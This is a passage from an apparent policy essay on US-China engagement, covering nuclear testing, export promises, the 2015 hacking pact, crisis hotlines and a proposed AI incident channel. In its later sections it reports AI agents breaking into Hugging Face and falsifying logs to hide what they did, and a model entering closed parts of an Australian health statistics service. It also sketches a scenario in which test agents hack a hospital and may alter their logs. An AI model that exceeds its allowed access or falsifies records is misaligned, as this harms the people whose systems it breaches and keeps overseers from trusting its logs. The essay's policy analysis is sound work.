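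China became increasingly isolated as the negotiations went on. The other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing by late 1992. France resumed in September 1995 but finished its last series the following January, which left China as the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested. China, which had called for disarmament for decades, had to oppose a UN resolution urging a halt to tests. It carried out its last test in July 1996 and announced a moratorium, which it said was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

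Johnston attributes China's decision to sign to concern for its image as a responsible power. *Coercive Engagement*, a study of US policy towards China, rejects socialisation as an explanation and argues that foreign governments used Beijing's own earlier commitments to leave it without an argument for refusing. A single signature does not show which account is right, because either motive would lead an official to sign.

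Money may also have played a part. Japan suspended its grants to China after the test of May 1995, and some analysts thought China then called off another test to avoid losing more aid. Japan also considered stopping its much larger soft loans. Soon after China signed the treaty, the two countries began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion. The Japanese loans support Ambrosetti's objection to Johnston's sharp distinction between reputation and material power.

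Shame did not always change China's conduct. China refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and resisted criticism of its human rights record. It seems to have been most sensitive to disapproval from developing countries, which it claimed to speak for, in a forum whose rules it accepted. The current AI dialogue has no such audience because only Americans and Chinese attend. A promise made at the United Nations would expose Beijing to more of this pressure, but also Washington.

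Nobody has shown that China has tested a nuclear weapon since 1996. In February 2026, days after New START expired, the United States accused it of a secret test in 2020. The organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Its instruments could miss a small enough explosion, which leaves room for doubt, as The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has never taken effect.

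### Exports to Iran and Pakistan

China long denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and American officials believed China had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. China joined the treaty in March 1992. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside it, had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one outside. China was also trying to repair its image after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

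Status helps explain why China joined the treaty, but American threats and inducements did more to stop particular sales. The table lists the main Chinese promises that Gill and Medeiros describe.

| Chinese promise | American pressure or inducement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| No more Silkworm anti-ship missiles for Iran, 1988 | An end to a freeze on easing technology exports | China helped Iran build its own version |
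| Observe the 1987 international guidelines on missile exports, 1991–92 | The lifting of sanctions | Probably no complete M-9 or M-11 missiles for Iran, but parts, machine tools and advice |
| No help for nuclear sites without international safeguards, 1996 | Threat of sanctions over magnets sold to Pakistan for enriching uranium | The Clinton administration judged that China complied |
| No more C-801 or C-802 anti-ship missiles for Iran, 1997 | Better relations before a summit | The CIA reported a halt in 1998; a 1999 press report described a contract to upgrade another Iranian missile |
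| No new nuclear projects in Iran, 1997 | A summit, and access to American nuclear technology | China cancelled a uranium conversion plant and shelved the sale of two power reactors |

China kept its nuclear promises better than its missile promises. Reactors take years to build and are harder to hide than missile parts such as gyroscopes, which can fit in a suitcase. China also accepted the limits on complete missiles but not the list of restricted parts, so its companies could sell a great deal without technically breaking a promise. The nuclear promises were ambiguous too. American officials said China had ended the reactor deal, but Chinese officials called it "suspended", and one implied that nuclear exports could resume.

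The United States may have changed China's conduct through persuasion as well as leverage. In 1996 the Clinton administration chose not to impose sanctions over China's sale of anti-ship missiles to Iran, and instead argued that arming Iran endangered China's own oil supplies from the Gulf. Medeiros, who later ran Asia policy in Barack Obama's White House, concludes in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that US diplomacy played a significant and enduring role both in China's gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation and in its changed behaviour. Because the United States also used threats and rewards, the separate effect of talks on Chinese views is hard to measure.

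Gill and Medeiros warned in 2000 that China might restart nuclear cooperation with Iran if its relations with Washington soured. Relations have since soured badly, but there is no public evidence that China revived the cancelled projects. By then its restraint no longer depended only on relations with Washington. China had published export regulations in 1997 and 1998, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and come to depend more on Gulf oil. The restraint may not extend to missile technology. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of supplying Iran with ingredients for missile fuel.

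Even a promise China kept could have a limited effect. After China cancelled the uranium conversion plant, Iran used Chinese designs to build one itself at Isfahan.

### The promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US-China promise about conduct in AI is an agreement on hacking. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, although hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government. Ministers were to review the agreement twice a year.

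The first results looked excellent. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) carried a Reuters report that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. Its figures came from the US security company FireEye, which had tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

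But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes it to several causes. Researchers had exposed Chinese hacking units in 2013. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial espionage, the first such charges against foreign officials. In 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against China. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, bringing their hackers under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for private gain. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit to Washington, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

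FireEye therefore saw the agreement as one point in a longer change. Its figures may also overstate that change, because they cover only the networks the company could observe. FireEye described the remaining hackers as more focused and still successful. If some had become better at hiding, the count would fall without any improvement in conduct.

The terms of the promise made breaches hard to prove. In early 2016, one hacking group returned to an American software company and looked at files on a navigation project, a technology with both commercial and military uses. The theft might have broken the agreement if the files went to a Chinese competitor, but it was ordinary espionage if they went to the armed forces. FireEye could see which files the hackers opened but not who would use them. Promises on AI share this problem because AI also has both commercial and military uses.

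The improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial gain. That December, US prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking dozens of technology companies. American officials said the campaign violated China's 2015 promise. China denied the accusations. Some of the hacking had probably moved from the military to the ministry, whose hackers were reputed to be more skilled.

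Ministers had held three rounds of the cyber dialogue by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with another, which met once, in October 2017. The Trade Representative's evidence of renewed hacking predates the tariffs that Washington imposed in July 2018, so the tariffs do not explain why hacking resumed. The end of the talks probably does not explain it either, because FireEye's figures suggest that the threat of punishment had done more than the talks to reduce hacking. Beijing had less reason to hold back once it had avoided the sanctions threatened in 2015. Neither government has formally renounced the agreement.

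### More warheads, few talks

China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly despite the arms control treaties it has joined. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had somewhat more than 200 warheads, while independent researchers put the number at about 320. The arsenal has since roughly doubled or tripled, depending on which estimate is right. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

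China can build more warheads without breaking the test ban, which doesn't limit their number. It can copy designs that it tested before 1996. Its diplomats have accepted limits on testing and exports, but never on the size of its arsenal.

China's conditions for negotiating have become harder to meet. According to Gill and Medeiros, China said in the early 1980s that it would consider strategic arms control talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was demanding "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. The American and Russian stockpiles are now more than four-fifths below their Cold War peak. Yet in a November 2025 policy paper, the Chinese government again called for drastic cuts by the two largest nuclear powers. When New START expired, the foreign ministry said China would not join disarmament negotiations at that stage, and in Shenzhen Xi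 promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks.

American missile defences are one reason for the build-up. Medeiros (2001) called them the central security dispute between the two countries, and Chinese planners still worry that the United States could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics. He argues that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make Washington treat their country with more respect and accept its rise. If he is right, China is now building warheads partly out of the same concern for status that helped bring it into the test ban.

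### Did engagement fail?

The Japan Times (2019) summarised the usual American account, in which engagement made China richer but not freer and so strengthened an aggressive autocracy. Critics of engagement generally claim that Washington expected the policy to liberalise China, that it failed to change Chinese behaviour abroad, and that the United States would be better off if it had never tried engagement.

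Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who served in the Obama administration and later in Joe Biden's, wrote in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that supporters of engagement had foreseen "inevitable and increasing openness" in China. Johnston (2019) replied in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that this was a caricature. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate in 1997 that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". National security adviser Sandy Berger said that trade was no substitute for a human rights policy. On Johnston's reading, officials expected Chinese society to become more liberal, which it did to some extent, but were much less sure that the government would.

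Johnston is right about most of the statements he quotes, but he interprets Bill Clinton's generously. In early 1997 Clinton said that nobody in China could hold back the spirit of liberty, adding, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston takes this as a prediction of pressure from below, but listeners could easily have heard a promise of democracy. The journalist James Mann, by contrast, asked in 2007 what would happen if China grew rich and remained a one-party state that suppressed organised dissent. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) revisited this warning, which has held up well.

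Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar who advised Vice President Dick Cheney, offers a different explanation for the failure in *Getting China Wrong* (2022). He argues that Washington underestimated the "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" of the Chinese Communist Party, according to The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*. Johnston's quotations don't refute this, since officials who never promised democracy could still have underestimated the party.

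Johnston argues that China's behaviour abroad should be judged against several international orders rather than one. He finds that China strongly supports the United Nations, moderately supports the trading system and opposes rules on political rights. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which he hoped engagement would increase China's participation: security partnerships, trade, arms control, cooperation against terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. Johnston argues that by 2019 China had become more supportive of international rules in all of them except human rights. MacroPolo (2019) similarly found that engagement had some successes but did not make Beijing a full partner.

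Johnston shows that China's behaviour changed during the years of engagement, but not that engagement caused the change. Examining each kind of conduct separately gives a better idea of the causes.

| Conduct | Change | Most likely causes | Did it outlast the incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Stopped in 1996 | Isolation and shame, with some pressure from Japanese aid | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
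| Nuclear exports | Fell sharply in the 1990s | American pressure, later Chinese law and interests | Largely |
| Missile exports | Fewer complete missiles, continued trade in parts | American sanctions and inducements | Partly |
| Commercial hacking | Fell from 2014, a problem again by 2018 | Criminal charges, threatened sanctions, military reform | No |
| Size of the nuclear arsenal | Large increase | Fear of American capabilities, desire for status | No restraint to outlast |
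| Treatment of political dissent | No lasting improvement, worse under Xi | The party's wish to keep power | No change to outlast |

The changes that lasted gained support inside China from specialist officials or new laws. Beijing's restraint on hacking had less of this domestic support and faded within about three years. Threats and rewards could start a change, but they seem to have sustained it only until China had its own reasons to continue.

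The table also bears on an assumption that gets less attention than the one about democracy. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) argues that American policy also relied on shared long-term interests leading to cooperation. The AI dialogue relies on the same assumption. China had an interest in a stable Gulf when it was selling missiles to Iran, but it took American pressure as well as arguments to get it to reduce the sales.

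The third claim, that the United States would be better off without engagement, is the hardest to test. Critics imagine that Washington would have had a two-decade head start in containing China. Johnston answers that an isolated China might have armed itself sooner, helped Iran and North Korea build nuclear weapons and put more pressure on Taiwan. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) stresses accidents of Chinese politics, such as Xi's victory over Li Keqiang in the 2007 succession contest. If so much depended on a party congress, American policy deserves less credit or blame. The export record slightly favours Johnston, because Washington would have had little trade or technology to withhold from a country it had already cut off.

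Recent judgements have been harsher. The Trump administration said in its *National Security Strategy* (2025) that three decades of American assumptions about China had been mistaken, yet within a year it had agreed to a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI. In *Breaking the Engagement* (2025), the political scientist David Shambaugh argues that American support for engagement collapsed as China under Xi stopped meeting the expectations behind it. He considers the hope of changing China more central to the policy than Johnston does.

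Many Chinese scholars also believe that Americans wanted to change China's political system, and see this as a threat. Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote in *The Plot Against China?* (2021) that relations had long rested on an unspoken bargain, in which the United States would not try to destabilise Communist rule and China would not deliberately weaken the American-led order. He wrote that many in China think the United States broke the bargain. American politicians confirm that suspicion when they complain that engagement failed to liberalise China. An AI safety agreement might arouse less suspicion because it would not require China to hold elections or release dissidents, unless it let American inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

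## Would a US-China channel for AI incidents work in a crisis?

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up several channels to prevent or respond to military accidents. In most of their serious disputes, Beijing has closed some of these channels or left calls unanswered. An AI incident channel would face the same risk. It would also depend on companies that may not know for weeks what their own systems have done.

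### Calls that nobody answered

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 committed the US and Chinese militaries to yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it set no rules for crews, and it provided no emergency line. For emergencies, the two countries have a Beijing-Washington hotline dating from 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries dating from 2008, according to a Lawfare article on AI hotlines.

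The US-China hotline was about a year old in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. President Bill Clinton called to explain that the bombing was a mistake, but Chinese President Jiang Zemin did not take his call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island with its crew of 24. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours neither they nor the foreign ministry answered the embassy's calls. China held the crew for eleven days. The maritime agreement was no help until September, when the two sides held a special meeting in Guam.

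| Date | Dispute | What Beijing did | When contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Bombing of the Belgrade embassy | Refused the president's call; suspended military exchanges | The leaders spoke after about a week |
| April 2001 | EP-3 collision | Left calls unanswered | An official met the ambassador about twelve hours later |
| August 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives | Cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on maritime safety; suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including climate talks | Climate talks after three months, maritime safety talks after twenty |
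| February 2023 | American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | Refused a call from the US defence secretary | The two defence chiefs held talks in April 2024 |
| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended talks on nuclear arms control | The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 promises a new dialogue |

There is at least one clear exception. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Li took both calls even though relations were very bad. In every dispute in the table, China was the aggrieved side and refused to talk to show its anger. In 2020 it was worried and wanted to know what the Americans were about to do. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that Beijing answers when it needs information and stays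 silent when it wants to protest. A serious AI incident could leave it both frightened and angry, so it is unclear whether it would answer.

### Two views of what a channel is for

Washington argues that governments most need crisis channels when relations are worst. When China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, the State Department complained that Beijing was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room when the Americans called.

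The United States doesn't always follow its own argument. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, a day before the Pentagon shot it down. The Americans would say that a crisis line, unlike a courtesy visit, is a necessity. Beijing has tended to treat both as part of a relationship that Washington must earn by respecting Chinese interests, above all on Taiwan. After refusing the defence secretary's call, the Chinese defence ministry said that shooting down the balloon had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Cancelling talks is also one of the few ways China can punish the United States without using force or damaging its own trade.

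Chinese officials have a second objection. American officials report that they compare safety measures to seat belts, which may lead drivers to go faster because they feel safer. On this view, American planes fly close to China because Washington expects to manage any accident, and they would stay further away if it could not. Agreeing on rules for safe interceptions would also mean accepting the flights as normal.

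Withholding contact has not obviously made anyone more careful, though the worry is reasonable in principle. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years, and most military talks were suspended for over half of those two years. The Pentagon reported fewer intercepts after the presidents restored military contacts at Woodside, but better relations may explain the drop just as well as the restored contacts do.

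The same objection applies to AI. If an American company's agents break into a Chinese network and the only consequence is a polite message, the company has little reason to test them more carefully next time. Beijing might reasonably ask that a notice come with some duty, such as stopping the test or paying for the damage.

Officials may also leave a call unanswered because they don't have permission to speak. The 2001 collision happened on a Sunday, and Chinese officials who answered the phone before the leadership had settled its account of events would have taken a personal risk. If that is why nobody answered, persuading Xi of the value of hotlines will not fix the problem, because the official on duty would still need permission.

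Beijing appears to have become more interested in managing crises. In Shenzhen, three days after the new American chip restrictions, Xi said that disagreements the two sides cannot settle at once "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", The Straits Times reported. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the recent emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But both men spoke while relations were warm, and the table covers what happens when relations are strained.

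### What is public about the AI channel

On 20 September 2026 in New York, the American team proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal excluded chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security. By the end of that week, the White House had announced an agreed channel, but its fact sheet did not include even that partial definition of an incident.

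| Question | What the governments have said in public |
|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Nothing. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider dialogue |
| What triggers a message? | "Incidents", without a definition; Bessent speaks of serious ones involving a country's own models |
| How fast? | Bessent wants swift notice, but there is no deadline |
| What must a message contain? | Nothing |
| What happens after it? | Nothing |

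*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) pointed out that a week after Bessent described the plan at a gala in New York on 10 November, public statements still did not specify the channel's staff, alert threshold or follow-up procedure. Beijing and Washington may have settled some of these details privately, but if they have agreed on a list of triggers, neither has a strong reason to hide that the list exists.

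Bessent's phrase about each side's own models would need to be more precise. If a criminal in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, Beijing would know nothing about the attack and could hardly be blamed for failing to report it promptly.

Outside experts interviewed by VOA disagree about where the threshold for using the channel should be. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident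 that affects nuclear command systems.

Triolo's threshold is probably better for building experience, because it would produce messages in ordinary months, but it might produce so many that officials stop reading them. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but neither team might have handled a message before the first emergency. The governments could use both thresholds, sending routine notices to technical staff and only harmful incidents to senior officials.

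A Chinese description of the agenda goes further than anything American officials have said publicly. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. It argued, in a text Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that without incident reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also called for a common scale for grading AI risks and a wider role for other countries. Washington will resist giving other countries that role. Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

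### How long it takes a company to notice

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how fast a warning could travel. Both began in tests at OpenAI.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began and at least four days after Hugging Face learned of it.

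The second accident was reported more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Most of those twelve weeks went by before anyone at the company knew. But the company then took another ten to forty days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out, even though Australia is a close American ally. No foreign ministry had to approve the message, and nobody in Canberra was likely to think the United States had attacked Australia's health statistics. The harm was small, which may have made the matter seem less urgent, so a more serious accident might be reported sooner.

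These are only two cases from one company, but they still count against the idea that a US-China line would mostly carry prompt warnings from the country where the accident began. Lawfare describes emergencies in which the two governments may have only minutes to act, such as an advanced AI system in a third country that starts gathering money and trying to enter critical infrastructure. A hotline could carry a message in minutes, but in both real cases the company had nothing to send for more than a week.

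### Forty hours in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of several hundred AI agents at 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, which is 10 a.m. on Saturday in Chengdu. A mistake in the set-up gives the agents internet access, and some of them break into a Chengdu hospital's records server.

**Hour 2.** Doctors can no longer open scans. The hospital disconnects its network and sends ambulances elsewhere. In California the test appears to be running normally.

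By hour 7, the national authorities in Beijing know about the incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial regulator, which then has an hour to report the most serious ones to Beijing. Investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud company's servers. They have reason to suspect the US government, because a year earlier China's security ministry publicly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time.

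At hour 20, an engineer in San Francisco looks into an automatic alert and finds that the agents have been talking to a machine in China. This timing is generous, since OpenAI needed nine days in July. The company's lawyers advise it to establish the facts before telling anyone, because an admission might lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and normally allows them fifteen days. For a loss of control, however, the law applies only if someone has died or been injured, and the company does not yet know about the ambulances. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that oblige big AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, news of this incident could go no further than the company.

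**Hour 26.** The company calls the FBI late on Saturday evening, Washington time. The FBI has to find out who is responsible for the channel. It could be the Treasury, the Commerce Department's testing centre or the White House. Before anyone tells Beijing that the break-in was an accident, officials have to ask the intelligence agencies whether they were also in the network. If they were, the message would be partly false. Even if they weren't, the agencies may object, because once a government denies the operations it did not carry out, its silence about others will seem like an admission.

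By hour 40, a message is ready. The security agencies have removed its description of the software flaw that the agents used, and the company has asked officials not to describe an unreleased model. It is 2 a.m. on Monday in Beijing. If the channel runs through the trade negotiators, the message may wait until morning. If it reaches a duty officer, he may not have the authority to acknowledge it.

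By then Chinese leaders have had only one explanation for 33 hours, that the United States deliberately attacked a hospital. The message gives them another, that software selected the target without anyone ordering it to. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face case had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. Such an explanation may well be true, but a hostile government would find it hard to believe. In June 1999 Clinton sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain that the embassy bombing had resulted from an outdated map and a series of missed checks. China rejected the explanation, and many Chinese people still reject it.

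The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about AI hotlines in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, the other government would have no obvious way to show that nobody had ordered an attack. He still thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

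In this example, five steps have to happen in time: the company notices the incident, the company reports it, the government checks the report, someone approves the text of the message, and someone in Beijing accepts it. If each step had an 80% chance of finishing in time, the chance that all five would is about 33%. At 95% per step, it is about 77%. These percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if the steps are independent, but a political crisis would probably slow several at once.

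Beijing could have shortened the delay by sending Washington the American addresses and intrusion times it already had at hour 7 and asking about them. US officials could then have called the cloud company, which knows who rents its servers, and reached the developer that night. In the Hugging Face case, too, the victim was the first to know. A channel used only to report incidents a government's own side has caused would miss these early warnings, so it should also carry questions, and each government should have to answer within a fixed number of hours. Asking would reveal something about China's monitoring, but a list of addresses would reveal little that the attacker doesn't already know.

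### The nuclear precedent of 1986

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive material that had drifted across the Baltic, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. On 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it that day.

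The convention answers in a few pages most of the questions that remain open about the AI channel.

| Question | The 1986 convention | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice? | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An AI system enters or damages a network in the other country without its developer's approval |
| When? | "Forthwith" | A first notice within hours of discovery |
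| What must it say? | The time, place and nature of the accident, with details to follow, including the likely cause | The time, the addresses affected, whether the activity has stopped |
| Who receives it? | Named contact points, available at all hours | The same |
| By what route? | Directly or through the IAEA | Directly or through computer emergency teams |
| What about secrets? | Notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary; states can mark information as confidential | Military systems voluntary at first; no need to disclose model details |

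The negotiators let each government decide whether to report accidents with its nuclear warheads, which avoided what could have been years of argument over making those reports mandatory. The nuclear powers said they would report them anyway. The US and Chinese governments could likewise start with incidents in company tests and leave military AI for later, though this would leave out the incidents most likely to start a war.

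In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a seven-level scale for grading nuclear events, from a minor anomaly to a major accident. Yuyuan Tantian wants a similar common scale for AI, but nuclear engineers had decades of accidents to base theirs on.

The convention doesn't penalize states for failing to report an accident, and they have sometimes stayed silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied an accident there. Foreign monitoring could at least establish that something had happened and roughly where. An AI intrusion leaves traces mainly in the victim's computers, and those may lead only to a rented server. A government that hopes nobody will find the source therefore has more to gain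 from staying silent about a hacking agent than about a damaged reactor.

Notification also doesn't prevent the accident, which is why Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next talks should turn to what developers must do before release. He is right, although a record of past incidents would help officials decide what to require.

### What would help a channel survive a break

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the 1998 maritime agreement as a model to argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and offers both sides some value. The maritime talks are still going after nearly thirty years, which supports their argument. But Chinese officers failed to turn up for an online session in December 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and the talks were among the first that Beijing cancelled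 in 2022. A dialogue built on this model can resume after a political break, but an incident channel has to keep working during one.

Keeping the channel separate from the dialogue would help, with its own document saying that neither government will suspend it over another dispute. Beijing could ignore the clause, but its list of cancelled talks in August 2022 did not include the leaders' hotline or the military telephone link, so it seems to treat communication lines differently from meetings. Even so, Beijing did not answer in February 2023. The people at each end therefore need standing permission to acknowledge a message, ask for basic facts and answer such questions without waiting for their leaders to agree on a position. They should be technical staff, as Triolo suggests, perhaps in existing safety institutes, rather than the trade negotiators.

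Routine use would make this permission easier to grant. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the United States and China need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Staff who exchange test messages every day and a list of minor incidents every month will discover a wrong translation or a contact who has changed jobs before it matters. Regular use would also make an unanswered message look like a decision rather than a possible oversight. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* also favours starting with information that the two sides lose little by sharing, before moving to closer cooperation.

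However, regular contact does not always keep a channel open. American and Chinese officers had held maritime safety talks for over two decades by 2022, but politicians controlled whether the talks continued, and China's leaders cancelled them that year because they were angry about Taiwan. They might leave a daily test message alone, since stopping it would attract no publicity.

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend as much on how well it protects sensitive information as on politics. If Chinese security services used an American notice to find and exploit a software flaw before its makers could fix it, Washington would stop sending notices. A short first message, limited to facts the victim can check, would give the other side little to exploit. It should carry no admission of legal fault, so that the company's lawyers have less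 reason to delay it. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* makes the case for a "lightweight, but formalized" mechanism, which fits this approach.

The message should also have a second route. In 1986 governments allowed for notice through the IAEA partly because some states would not deal with each other directly. China's national computer emergency team already belongs to international networks of such teams, which routinely warn each other about attacks. A Chinese technician might accept a warning from one of these teams even if a Chinese minister would refuse the same warning from the Pentagon. Kratsios's suspicion of global governance would be an obstacle to using an international network, although such a network has no governing authority.

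None of these measures would make the explanation believable. For that, the American side would have to show Chinese investigators evidence, such as the test logs, which the agents may have altered. The two governments could agree in advance on what each would show after an accident, and companies could store a copy of their logs where the agents cannot reach it. In a quiet month, this might persuade Beijing that the break-in at a hospital was a test gone wrong. If the same break-in happened while Chinese and American warships were facing each other near Taiwan, it probably would not, and the channel could at most get both governments to wait a few hours before responding.

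The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over its renewal could be an early test of the channel. If trade talks broke down and the two governments kept exchanging test messages, that would be better evidence that the channel would work in a crisis than anything they have announced so far. They could make that evidence public by publishing the date of the last successful test.

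## Does engagement legitimise or strengthen the rival?

Even a crisis line that worked would have opponents in Washington and Beijing. American critics say that AI talks make China's use of AI for repression look acceptable, give Chinese engineers new knowledge, and allow them time to catch up. They also worry that Americans will relax because someone seems to be dealing with the danger. Chinese critics suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind.

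### Respectability for a surveillance state

In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to collect information on residents. The app was part of a system that flagged people for investigation, in some cases for using an unusual amount of electricity. That October the United States put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist for their part in the repression there.

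Critics who call the AI dialogue a gift to the Chinese government assume that meeting Chinese officials as partners in responsible AI raises the government's standing, that higher standing makes repression easier, and that this harm outweighs any gain in safety. The first assumption is plausible. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, which regulators first used to control what AI said online. He opposes copying the system because much of it conflicts with free speech, but the Chinese government would still welcome the praise.

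It is less clear that talks make repression easier. China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so an AI dialogue adds little to its standing. Governments can also condemn a rival while negotiating with it. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, when his diplomats were discussing missiles with Soviet officials in Geneva.

### South Africa and Helsinki

Chester Crocker, who ran Africa policy in Reagan's State Department, believed that private persuasion would achieve more with South Africa's white government than public condemnation. From 1981, the United States followed his policy of "constructive engagement", relaxing some export restrictions and opposing UN sanctions. South Africa made some reforms, including ending the pass laws, which controlled where black people could live and work. But a new constitution in 1983 still gave the black majority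 no vote for parliament, and the government answered the township uprising of 1984 with troops and a state of emergency.

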